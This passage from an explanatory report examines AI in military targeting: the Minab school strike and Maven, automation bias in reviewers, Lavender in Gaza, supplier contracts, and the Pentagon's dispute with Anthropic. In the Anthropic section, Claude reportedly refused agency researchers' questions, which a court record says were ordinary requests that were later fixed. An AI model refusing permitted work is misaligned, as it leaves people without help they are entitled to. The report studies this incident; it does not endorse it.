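- Bloomberg wrote in June of an estimated 120 children and nearly 200 people in all.

The Airwars count is the most trustworthy because it is based on names that others can check. The figure of 168 children is doubtful because the Associated Press describes 168 as state media's total for everyone killed. Someone may have mistaken that total for the number of children.

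### What the Pentagon has published

By late November, the Pentagon had apparently still published no findings on the strike. A preliminary inquiry concluded by early March that the United States was probably responsible, according to officials who spoke to several news organisations. An Air Force general from outside Central Command then led a full investigation and in April submitted a report, which Central Command has held since. In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff they meant to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

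Evidence other than leaks also points to American responsibility. Just Security cites a video, located by the research group Bellingcat, of a Tomahawk hitting the naval base next to the school on the same day, and notes that no other country in the war is known to operate the missile. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that fragments Iranian television displayed in front of the school also look like parts of a Tomahawk, though nobody could confirm that they came from the school. President Trump said in July that he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

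The school's separation from the base is also well established, since anyone can buy the images that show it. But the accounts of the analyst's remark, the bypassed alerts and the reliance on Maven all come from anonymous sources, some of whom may have reasons to blame a commander, another agency or software. Several outlets repeat these claims, but most of their reports are based on Bloomberg's or CNN's, so they add little support.

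Analysts normally assess the damage after a strike in three stages. According to CNN's sources, analysts completed the first two within a week, but by early July nobody had ordered the third, a full review of the imagery and other intelligence. Another US official told CNN that the independent investigation was supposed to replace the third stage.

In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The American inquiry is not known to have gone that far. The mission said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Just Security says a war crime requires intent and considers negligence easier to prove, unless someone had specifically warned commanders that the label was wrong. The alerts that CNN describes were about the age of the records, not this building,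 so they don't settle that dispute.

### People, old data or Maven

People first argued about whether AI had caused the strike. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti in March that humans were to blame, because analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. The New York Times (2026) reported that officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

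In September, officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Bloomberg wrote that it was unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was primarily responsible for the data. They added that users often form their own understanding of what such tools do, which can differ from the contract.

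These accounts are compatible. The officials who spoke in March explained how the label became wrong and went uncorrected, while those who spoke in September explained why so few people questioned it just before the attack. Palantir can also be right about its contract, since users may rely on software for something its contract doesn't require. Nothing published shows that software decided to attack the school. But staff entered the site into Maven with its old label, and it came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Just Security suggests that such processing can give an old label "a false aura of analytical confidence".

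The accounts from CNN and Bloomberg are harder to reconcile. If the platform was already warning officers about old records, it is odd that staff failed to check them because they expected software to flag them. Perhaps the alerts appeared in a different program, or only senior officers saw them. A planner who received the target after a commander had dismissed the alert would have seen no warning and could have taken that as a sign that the record was current. The full report should be able to settle this, because the platform presumably recorded who dismissed which alert.

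If old records were common, the alert also gave commanders little information. Suppose 600 of 1,000 targets carry the same age warning and one of the 600 is a school. Commanders would know that the list needs work, but not which records to check first.

### What would have broken the chain

Connecting the analyst's tool to the target database would have fixed the problem in 2019 only if someone had been responsible for reading the remark and deciding whether to change the label. Analysts presumably write many remarks, most of them about minor changes such as new sheds and moved fences. A stricter design would stop any target with an unresolved remark from entering a strike list. Resolving the remark in this case would have taken one person perhaps an hour of looking at the pictures.

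With an expiry date, somebody would have to recheck each record even if no analyst had noticed a change. The staff time this takes depends on how long a record stays valid. The table assumes a command with 10,000 records of fixed sites, of which 1 per cent change use each year. It also assumes that an analyst needs one working day to renew a record and works 220 days a year.

| Records expire after | Renewals a year | Analysts needed | Wrong records at any time |
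|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10,000 | 45 | about 50 |
| 2 years | 5,000 | 23 | about 100 |
| 5 years | 2,000 | 9 | about 250 |
| 10 years | 1,000 | 5 | about 490 |

In this invented example, shortening the period from ten years to two takes 18 more analysts and removes almost 400 wrong records. A real command could estimate its own numbers by renewing a random sample of records and counting how many had changed. It could also set shorter periods for sites inside towns, where buildings are more likely to change use and mistakes kill more people.

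The Minab record shows two ways an expiry rule can fail. Staff reviewed the building several times after 2019, so a rule that counted from the last review would have made the record look current. The rule therefore has to count from the newest evidence of what the building is used for. It also has to block the strike rather than just issue a warning. If CNN's sources are right, the platform already had something close to an expiry warning, and commanders could ignore it. A block would still need an exception for emergencies, but an officer could be required to sign for each target individually instead of approving a whole list at once.

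Commanders would object that a block removes too many targets from the opening attack. This objection is strong for mobile launchers, which may be gone an hour later, but weaker for buildings, which will still be there after someone has checked them. Delay does matter at a naval base, because crews and boats can leave after the first bombs fall, and the planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. But the base at Minab was a lawful target whether or not the school was on the list, so removing one doubtful building would have weakened the attack very little.

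The dates suggest that a rule requiring fresh images might not have been enough. Targeting officials were using imagery that hadn't been updated for seven years, according to The New York Times, as cited by Bloomberg. A picture from 2019 would have been taken after the walls and play markings appeared, so it may already have shown a school to anyone who studied the yard. Reviewers who look at a single image tend to see what the label leads them to expect, and Albergotti notes that without an older image for comparison they had little reason to doubt the label. The rule should therefore require a new image, a comparison with the image on which analysts based the label, and a written statement of what the building is now.

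Checking each target automatically against public maps is probably the cheapest of these measures. The school's play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017, the school had had an online presence for years, and Reuters found it in a list of Iranian businesses. A command would first have to copy the map data onto its secret network, because looking up targets one at a time on a public website could reveal them. Because Iran could label its bases as schools, a match should send the target to a person for review rather than remove it automatically. The lack of a match should not be taken as evidence that a target is military, since many real schools are missing from maps.

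All of these measures were possible with technology available before 2026. The case counts as a weakness that came from choices because the record was wrong years before the war, at least one analyst had noticed, and several of the measures were affordable. It is less certain that any one of them would have saved the school, since commanders in a hurry might have overridden an expiry block or a map alert just as they reportedly bypassed the warnings they had.

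### Whether more AI would have helped

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can read far more than human analysts can and even an internet search could have revealed the school. This is plausible, but it depends on the software's access to data. A language model limited to the target database would have found the site listed as a naval facility, as everyone else did. To identify the school, it would have needed the analyst's remark, the newer images or the public web. Albergotti also reports that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, not to re-examine fixed ones already on its lists.

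Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. It has caught some anomalies, according to one unnamed person familiar with the work. The Pentagon announced a similar project of its own in June. Nobody has published how many wrong records either tool finds, how many it misses or how many false alarms it raises.

Whether such a tool reduces errors also depends on what people do once they have it. Suppose that 20 buildings on a list are civilian and that careful reviewers find 15 of them. A tool that catches 80 per cent of the remaining five leaves one. If the reviewers relax because they trust the tool and find only four, the tool catches about 13 of the remaining 16 and leaves three. If they relax because they believe in a check that does not exist, all 16 stay on the list. This last case is closest to what Bloomberg's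 sources describe at Central Command.

Using more AI to build target lists faster would therefore have made things worse unless checking had increased too. AI that compared each record with newer evidence would probably have flagged the school, if someone had given it that evidence and a commander had been obliged to act on the result. The Pentagon could test such a tool before another war by giving it old records for buildings now known to be schools and clinics, withholding their current use, and counting how many it flags. Maven's screen should also show the planner which checks the software has run on a target and the date of the newest evidence it used.

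## How operators review what the system recommends

Displaying the date of the newest evidence helps only if the planner can act on it. To catch and reject a wrong recommendation, a reviewer needs information from outside the system, time to examine it, the skill to interpret it and the authority to refuse. If any one of these is missing, the review can become a formality. An analyst with a recent satellite image, a free hour and 20 years' experience still can't stop a strike if her commander has told her to approve the whole list.

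An interface can discourage independent review even when all the evidence is available. If the screen shows a cropped picture labelled "launcher, 0.9" and keeps the full video three clicks away, most busy reviewers will judge from the picture alone. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, warn that operators over-trust a system particularly when it merges several steps of analysis into one recommendation. Operators who see only the final recommendation can't tell which step went wrong.

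Quotas weaken the authority to refuse. If a targeting cell must give its commander 200 targets by evening, someone has to find a replacement for each one refused, and careful officers look less productive. Regan's Lieber Institute article reports observers' argument that orders to strike as many targets in Gaza as quickly as possible left people less able to weigh all the evidence.

Senior officials can miss a wrong recommendation even from an ordinary phone. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) describes how US officials accidentally included a journalist in a Signal chat about an imminent military operation in Yemen. One official's iPhone had stored the wrong number after an incorrect "contact suggestion". The encryption worked, but nobody had checked that the number belonged to the contact it was saved under.

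### Seventy-two seconds

Army leaders hope that units using Maven will be able to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, each choosing or dismissing a target, according to Probasco. She also describes a targeting cell of roughly 20 people. She does not combine the two figures, and the army may intend more people to share the work. If 20 people did it alone, each would make 50 decisions an hour:

3,600 seconds ÷ 50 = 72 seconds per decision

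If a system recommends 1,000 targets an hour and 20 people review them, they have an average of 72 seconds for each one. That may be enough to confirm a tank in an open field, but it is too short to find an older image of a building, compare it with a new one and telephone someone who knows the area. If a proper check takes ten minutes, 20 people can complete 120 an hour, and the other 880 recommendations go without one. Requiring two people to review every target would cut each reviewer's time per target to 36 seconds.

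The figure of 1,000 decisions an hour is a goal, and no public record shows a unit sustaining it in combat. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes a "1,000 Decisions an hour" exercise in June 2023 as a way to make sure the corps's data was ready, so the exercise may have tested the flow of data more than anyone's judgement. According to the same account, the corps could complete its approval process for sensitive targets within two hours. A force can therefore keep a slower review for difficult cases, but someone has to recognise them first, and nothing in the target record for the Minab school marked it as sensitive.

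Suppose that 100 of a system's 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If reviewers catch half of the errors, 50 get through, but if they are rushed and catch only a fifth, 80 do. A more accurate system may help less than its supplier expects, because reviewers can respond by checking less.

| Wrong recommendations in 1,000 | Share that reviewers catch | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Half | 50 |
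| 100 | A fifth | 80 |
| 50 | Half | 25 |
| 50 | A fifth | 40 |
| 50 | None | 50 |

If reviewers have been catching half of a system's errors, and they stop checking once the supplier halves the error rate, as many errors pass as before. There is some evidence that people relax in this way. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more over-reliance errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

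If one reviewer catches half of 100 errors, adding a second who also catches half would reduce the missed errors from 50 to 25, but only if the two reviewers tend to miss different things. If both read the same out-of-date record, the second may catch none of the errors the first missed.

### The reporting on Lavender

The best-known account of hurried review is an April 2024 report by the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. According to a later +972 Magazine article, six Israeli intelligence officers told the two publications that the army used Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Fortune (2024) says the report claimed that Lavender gave people scores from 1 to 100 and that the army knew it was right only about 90 per cent of the time. Democracy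 Now! puts the number of people marked at up to 37,000.

According to the passage quoted by Longreads (2024), early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists and did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was male. The officers described pressure for more targets, and said they attacked people with lower scores when they ran short of targets.

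One person spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Spending half an hour on each would take more than 2,300 shifts. If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target is male would catch a woman whom the system had wrongly marked, but would not distinguish a fighter from a male civilian. Lowering the required score probably raised the error rate, because it added people whom the system had rated as less likely to be fighters.

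The Israeli military rejects this account. It says Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, in a statement quoted by Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). It also says analysts must check each target independently. The Conversation reports this alongside an Israeli source's remark that reviewing every target was "not feasible at all". Both statements could be true, since an army can require analysts to check every target but give them too many to check.

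Later assessments disagree. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, concludes that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy. Its author had earlier argued that another Israeli system, Gospel, had a more limited role in targeting, but says the reporting on Lavender challenged many assumptions. The article also cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted.

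Neither assessment includes a measured review time. The 20-second figure comes from one officer describing his or her own practice, so it cannot be treated as an average. But if commanders set the threshold and excused officers from examining the intelligence, the weakness lay in those orders, and teaching individual officers to be more sceptical would not have fixed it. The article that revealed Lavender, reposted by Green Social Thought, reports that the commander of Israel's intelligence unit 8200 had written of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, and a designer who regards review as a bottleneck will try to shorten it.

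### What the experiments measured

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A person may act on a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Some staff at US Central Command reportedly made the second kind of error before the Minab strike, when they expected Maven to flag old intelligence.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, responded to advice. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds to look at each partly obscured aircraft. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could change their initial answer.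 This advice was randomly right or wrong.

The researchers expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because beginners tend to be overconfident. The results fitted this. People with the least AI background changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among those with more background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most.

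The effect was small, and the main statistical model of responses to AI advice explained less than 2 per cent of the variation. The measure also counted every change of answer, so it did not distinguish participants whom the AI had corrected from those it had misled. On average, participants got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, little better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice from any source.

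Kahn and colleagues repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and this time counted errors. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of switching to its answer, compared with 18.2 per cent for the civilians, and the margins of error do not overlap.

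This is encouraging, but military training may not be the reason. The civilians had taken the test three years earlier, when AI was less familiar. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right compared with 52 per cent for the civilians, although the researchers adjusted for this and for knowledge of AI. Most importantly, the cadets were answering a survey that typically took 12 minutes, with no quota and no commander waiting for a list. The result is therefore weak evidence of how they would act ten hours into a bombing campaign.

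The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Trusting such a description is sensible only if the testing behind it is real.

Language models give written reasons for their advice, which could make a mistake more persuasive. In a 2025 preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan advice from ChatGPT on six cases. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent, compared with about 85 per cent for the others, although all 44 had completed 20 hours of AI training. Diagnosis differs from targeting, but the result is a reason not to rely on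 training alone.

### Distrust and the loss of skill

People can also reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion and report rates of 44 per cent for cadets and 45 per cent for civilians. These figures are probably misleading. The number of trials suggests that they include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change when the AI agreed with them. The advice was also right only half the time, so participants lost little by ignoring it completely.

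Distrust still matters outside the experiment. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research showing that people trust a normally reliable system less after seeing it fail. Only 15 per cent of the hypothetical launcher detector's alerts were correct, so an analyst who learned to dismiss them all would be right 85 per cent of the time but would miss all 90 launchers the detector had found.

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment, reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to look for tools in pictures resembling baggage scans. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. A very accurate system's errors are also rare, which may help explain why the remaining mistakes become harder for reviewers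 to catch as automation improves.

Poorly trained reviewers, like the Patriot crews of 2003, start without the skill to judge for themselves, and others can lose that skill if they never work without the system. Some of the clearest measurements of this loss come from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths. Doctors working without AI found at least one growth in 28 per cent of examinations before its introduction and in 22 per cent afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients may explain some of the fall.

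Regular practice without the software should slow such a loss, as long as analysts find out whether they were right. In war they often can't. Müller and colleagues point out that a code has visibly failed when an enemy reads a message and acts on it, but nobody can observe what would have happened if a government had decided differently about going to war. A targeting error is easier to establish, because someone can check whether a building was a school, but the analyst who approved the target will learn the answer only if someone investigates and tells them.

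### Whether people do better alone

People working without the software also make mistakes, and removing it would bring back the slow, manual work where many of those mistakes happened. People also defer to other people when they shouldn't. The cadets changed their answers about as often after advice from a human analyst as after advice from an AI.

A fair comparison is between an unaided team and a team that uses the software and reviews its recommendations. Suppose that analysts working by hand produce 100 targets a day, of which 15 are wrong. With the software they produce 1,000, of which 50 are still wrong after review. The error rate has fallen from 15 to 5 per cent, but the number of wrong targets has risen from 15 to 50. If the commander needs only 100 targets, the software is clearly better, because only about five of them would be wrong. But if the force attacks all 1,000 because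 it can, more people may die by mistake, even though each recommendation is more reliable.

Twenty analysts working by hand may also catch one another's mistakes, whereas a shared model gives all of them the same wrong answer.

### How well the remedies work

One remedy is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Participants in both aircraft experiments did this, yet the young civilians still switched to the AI's wrong answer about 18 per cent of the time. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so the results can't show how much judging first helped. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several designs and found that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they had to decide first, wait for the AI's answer or ask for it than when the screen displayed the answer with an explanation. They also liked the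 more demanding designs least, so a unit in a hurry would be tempted to turn them off. Judging first is impractical when the task is to summarise thousands of pages, because doing it by hand would defeat the purpose of the software.

Explaining a system's output to operators is a limited remedy for misplaced trust. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations could increase misplaced trust if they were too simple or took a lot of mental effort to follow. The review also found that the best designs make people question the output and verify it independently.

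Reviewers can check a recommendation's sources and their age if the system displays them, but commanders reportedly disregarded warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike. The display would be more useful if it also showed when several reports come from the same original, so that reviewers don't count them as independent sources. Reviewers would still need time to check the sources and permission to withhold approval of a target.

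Supervisors can measure reviewers' vigilance by planting recommendations they know are wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into baggage scans. A supervisor needs roughly 100 planted errors to estimate the catch rate to within about ten percentage points. If one recommendation in 50 is planted, reviewers must work through 5,000 recommendations, which would take five hours at the army's stated goal of 1,000 an hour, or 50 days at 100 a day.

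False recommendations planted to test reviewers have to resemble real mistakes, such as a school still labeled as a military site. If they are obvious, reviewers will score well but continue to miss real mistakes. Supervisors also need a reliable way to remove every false recommendation that a reviewer approves, or the test could cause a strike on the wrong building. During a war, it would be safer to run the test on a separate copy of the platform.

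Only a limit on workload gives reviewers more time. A commander could measure how long a proper check takes and cap the number of approvals accordingly. With 20 reviewers each spending ten minutes per check, the cap would be 120 an hour. Some real targets would escape while awaiting approval, so the cap could be higher for mobile launchers than for buildings. Designers and commanders can set these priorities more calmly before a war than during one.

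Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that people carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting process, and that one named person be accountable for each engagement. They test neither proposal. At the army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, ten-minute checks would require 167 reviewers for one stage and 500 for three. Without enough reviewers or a lower decision rate, the named person would be accountable for checks that nobody had time to make.

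## Contracts and dependence on suppliers

A contract signed years earlier may limit what reviewers are allowed to see and how an army can fix a faulty model. Suppose an army rents the launcher detector from a company, and the model starts missing launchers in the first snow. By then the army's drones have recorded thousands of pictures of launchers in snow. If the contract gives the company the rights to those pictures, the army can't pass them to a rival firm to train a better model. If the army has no right to inspect the training data, it can't find out whether the data included snow. If only the company may change the model, the army has to wait for the next release. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company can switch it off.

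Changing suppliers also gets harder over time, because the army builds its screens, training courses and procedures around the product. Buyers call this supplier lock-in. Any of these contract terms can be a latent weakness, because the army doesn't notice a missing right until it needs it, for example when snow falls, the price rises or it has a dispute with the supplier.

### Thirteen purchases

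The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found several of these weaknesses when it examined 13 purchases by four federal agencies, including four by the Pentagon, for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). GAO chose the purchases for variety, so the sample can't show how common each weakness is.

The clearest failure over data rights was at a civilian agency, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which bought software that assesses disaster damage from aerial photographs. FEMA didn't obtain certain data rights when it signed the contract, so it couldn't share the model's results with state governments or other federal agencies. A military with the same contract might be unable to share its AI's detections with an ally. Maven's officials at the imagery agency spent two days with lawyers and contracting staff working out which rights they needed to keep later contracts competitive,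 and still wanted more training afterwards. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, argues that the Pentagon often can't train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts don't secure the rights.

FEMA also gave up the right to require testing in order to meet a deadline. It ordered a planning tool under an existing contract, which limited the terms it could add, so it couldn't make the supplier test the tool after the award. The Pentagon made a similar choice with Maven. To get new capabilities quickly, it first funded the project without well-defined requirements, and officials later found that they could not hold suppliers to the weekly deliveries the work depended on. They have since added requirements to follow-on contracts, and they buy small trials from several firms before committing to a large purchase.

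Lock-in can also make a high price harder to refuse. One proposal for targeting software on the army's planned XM-30 combat vehicle would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The army rejected it and is looking for a cheaper licence. Refusing would have been much harder if the army had already built the vehicles around the software.

None of the four agencies required officials to record what they learned. FEMA's staff noticed that the damage model was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected it to perform worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier but kept no record, and the agency continued using the supplier for another 12 months. Another office using the same contract would have had to identify these problems for itself. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to collect and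 share such lessons.

### Supervised engineers on Pentagon systems

Contracts also determine who maintains a system after delivery. ProPublica reported in *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (2025) that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems that held sensitive but unclassified data. Because the rules restricted foreigners' access to such data, Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, entered the engineers' commands for them. Many escorts had far less technical skill than the engineers, and one told ProPublica that they couldn't really tell whether the work was malicious.

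No public evidence shows that anyone used the arrangement to spy. Microsoft could have had cleared engineers do the work themselves, though probably at a higher cost.

Within days of the report, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China for this work. In August 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced an outside audit and a separate Pentagon investigation. New cloud rules that September barred suppliers from using staff in adversary countries and required technically qualified escorts and a record of what foreign engineers did. Congress wrote a ban into law in December. Engineers in other foreign countries can still work under escort. The record of their work helps only if someone who understands it reads it.

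### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's Claude was about whether a supplier may limit how a military uses its model. The company's usage policy for military customers had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). With those terms in place, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

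That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

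The government answered that elected leaders and commanders decide how to fight, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to either limit. A commander can't base a plan on software that may require a call for permission during a battle. Michael also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation.

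On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either exclude it as a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats were inconsistent, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. On 27 February, the day before the Iran campaign began, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. This designation lets the Pentagon keep a company out of contracts for sensitive systems, even as a subcontractor.

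The Pentagon gave itself about six months to remove Claude and used Anthropic's models in the war in the meantime, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC's reporting.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down the first, made under a law that concerns sabotage by an "adversary". She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

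Her order also addresses whether Anthropic could shut down a Claude model the Pentagon is using. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed model does not change and that the company can't alter it, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asks it. An update means replacing the whole model, after the Pentagon and the cloud providers have tested the new one.

In September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the second designation. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the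 second law covers manipulation by "any person", so the majority did not require hostile intent, though the dissenting judge would have.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents on which the majority partly relied. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would violate its terms of use. The California order makes both look less serious. According to the order, the refusals came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix them. The second incident may be the one in the California record, in which an unnamed executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

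Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The second designation remains in force.

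Also on 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still a risk because its terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits in the court record.

### Dependence on both sides

The evidence for a remote off switch is weak, but the majority's argument about training is stronger. A developer's training influences which requests a model refuses, and a buyer can't remove a refusal by changing the contract. But this is true of every supplier, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. A supplier can also decline to deliver the next version, leaving the force with a model that gradually becomes outdated.

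Anthropic depended on the Pentagon too. Its limits on the use of Claude were purely contractual, and it couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it had to trust the Pentagon to respect them. Anthropic told the appeals court that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

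Seventeen former national security officials argue that the Anthropic ruling will discourage other developers from setting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). A Trump-aligned think tank has urged the court to leave the ruling in place, citing Anthropic's statements about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

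The Pentagon made itself vulnerable by relying on one company for the advanced models on its most highly classified networks. It accepted that company's terms in 2025 and rejected them in 2026. On 1 May it increased the number of companies whose models it authorises on those networks from one to eight, War on the Rocks reports. It could probably have qualified a second supplier before the dispute over terms.

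A presidential memorandum in June ordered an end to contracts with companies that limit what the Pentagon can do with their technology. This makes suppliers less likely to refuse a lawful mission. It also gives them a reason to keep quiet about uses for which they think their models are unreliable, so the Pentagon needs to be able to identify those uses itself.

### What section 1513 requires

Section 1513 of the 2026 defence authorisation act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, including source code, training data and model weights. The framework must cover continuous monitoring as well as insider threats, data poisoning, tampering and theft. Its strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that for national security systems.

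The Pentagon must then use its purchasing regulations or a similar measure to require companies that develop, deploy, store or host its AI to follow these practices. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) says the framework will also become part of the programme that certifies contractors' cybersecurity.

The section sets no date for finishing the framework. It requires a progress update to Congress within 180 days, a deadline that fell in mid-June 2026, and requires the Pentagon to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. It mainly addresses theft and tampering. It gives the Pentagon no rights to operational data and no help in changing suppliers, so a company could meet every requirement and still stop the army from reusing its own pictures of launchers in snow.

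### Ways to depend less on one supplier

Having several suppliers protects a force if one of them withdraws, but each supplier adds models to assess. If each of eight suppliers released a new model every three months and a team needed three weeks to assess each one, the 32 models would require 96 weeks of work a year, enough to occupy two teams almost fully. A single supplier's models would require 12 weeks. The Pentagon's rule that it should adopt new models within 30 days of release leaves little time for them to wait for assessment. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon has not added the evaluation staff or equipment to match its longer list of suppliers. Having eight models also does not reduce dependence on the platform that connects them, and Palantir is still the only supplier of Maven.

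The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the internal numbers that anyone needs to download and run it. A force can keep such a model on its own computers and, if the licence allows, retrain it on its own pictures. The developer can't take back the copy but usually has no duty to repair it, so the force needs its own maintenance staff.

A model's published weights don't reveal what data the developer used or whether someone poisoned that data. An enemy can also download the same model and practise fooling it. According to AGORA, the 2026 act bars the Pentagon from using certain AI products, although the defence secretary can grant waivers case by case.

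A force that builds its own models controls the data, the updates and the limits on use, provided it can find people with the skills to build them. Officials at every agency GAO interviewed said they had too little access to technical experts. Even after the Pentagon finds an engineer, a security clearance takes most of a year, according to War on the Rocks. Army officials told GAO that buyers often count the cost of training a model but forget the computing needed to run it for years. In-house work therefore makes most sense for narrow tools such as the launcher detector, because the army may own the best pictures for training them and they have few civilian buyers. Large language models are the weakest case for in-house work, since companies invested more than $250 billion in AI in 2024.

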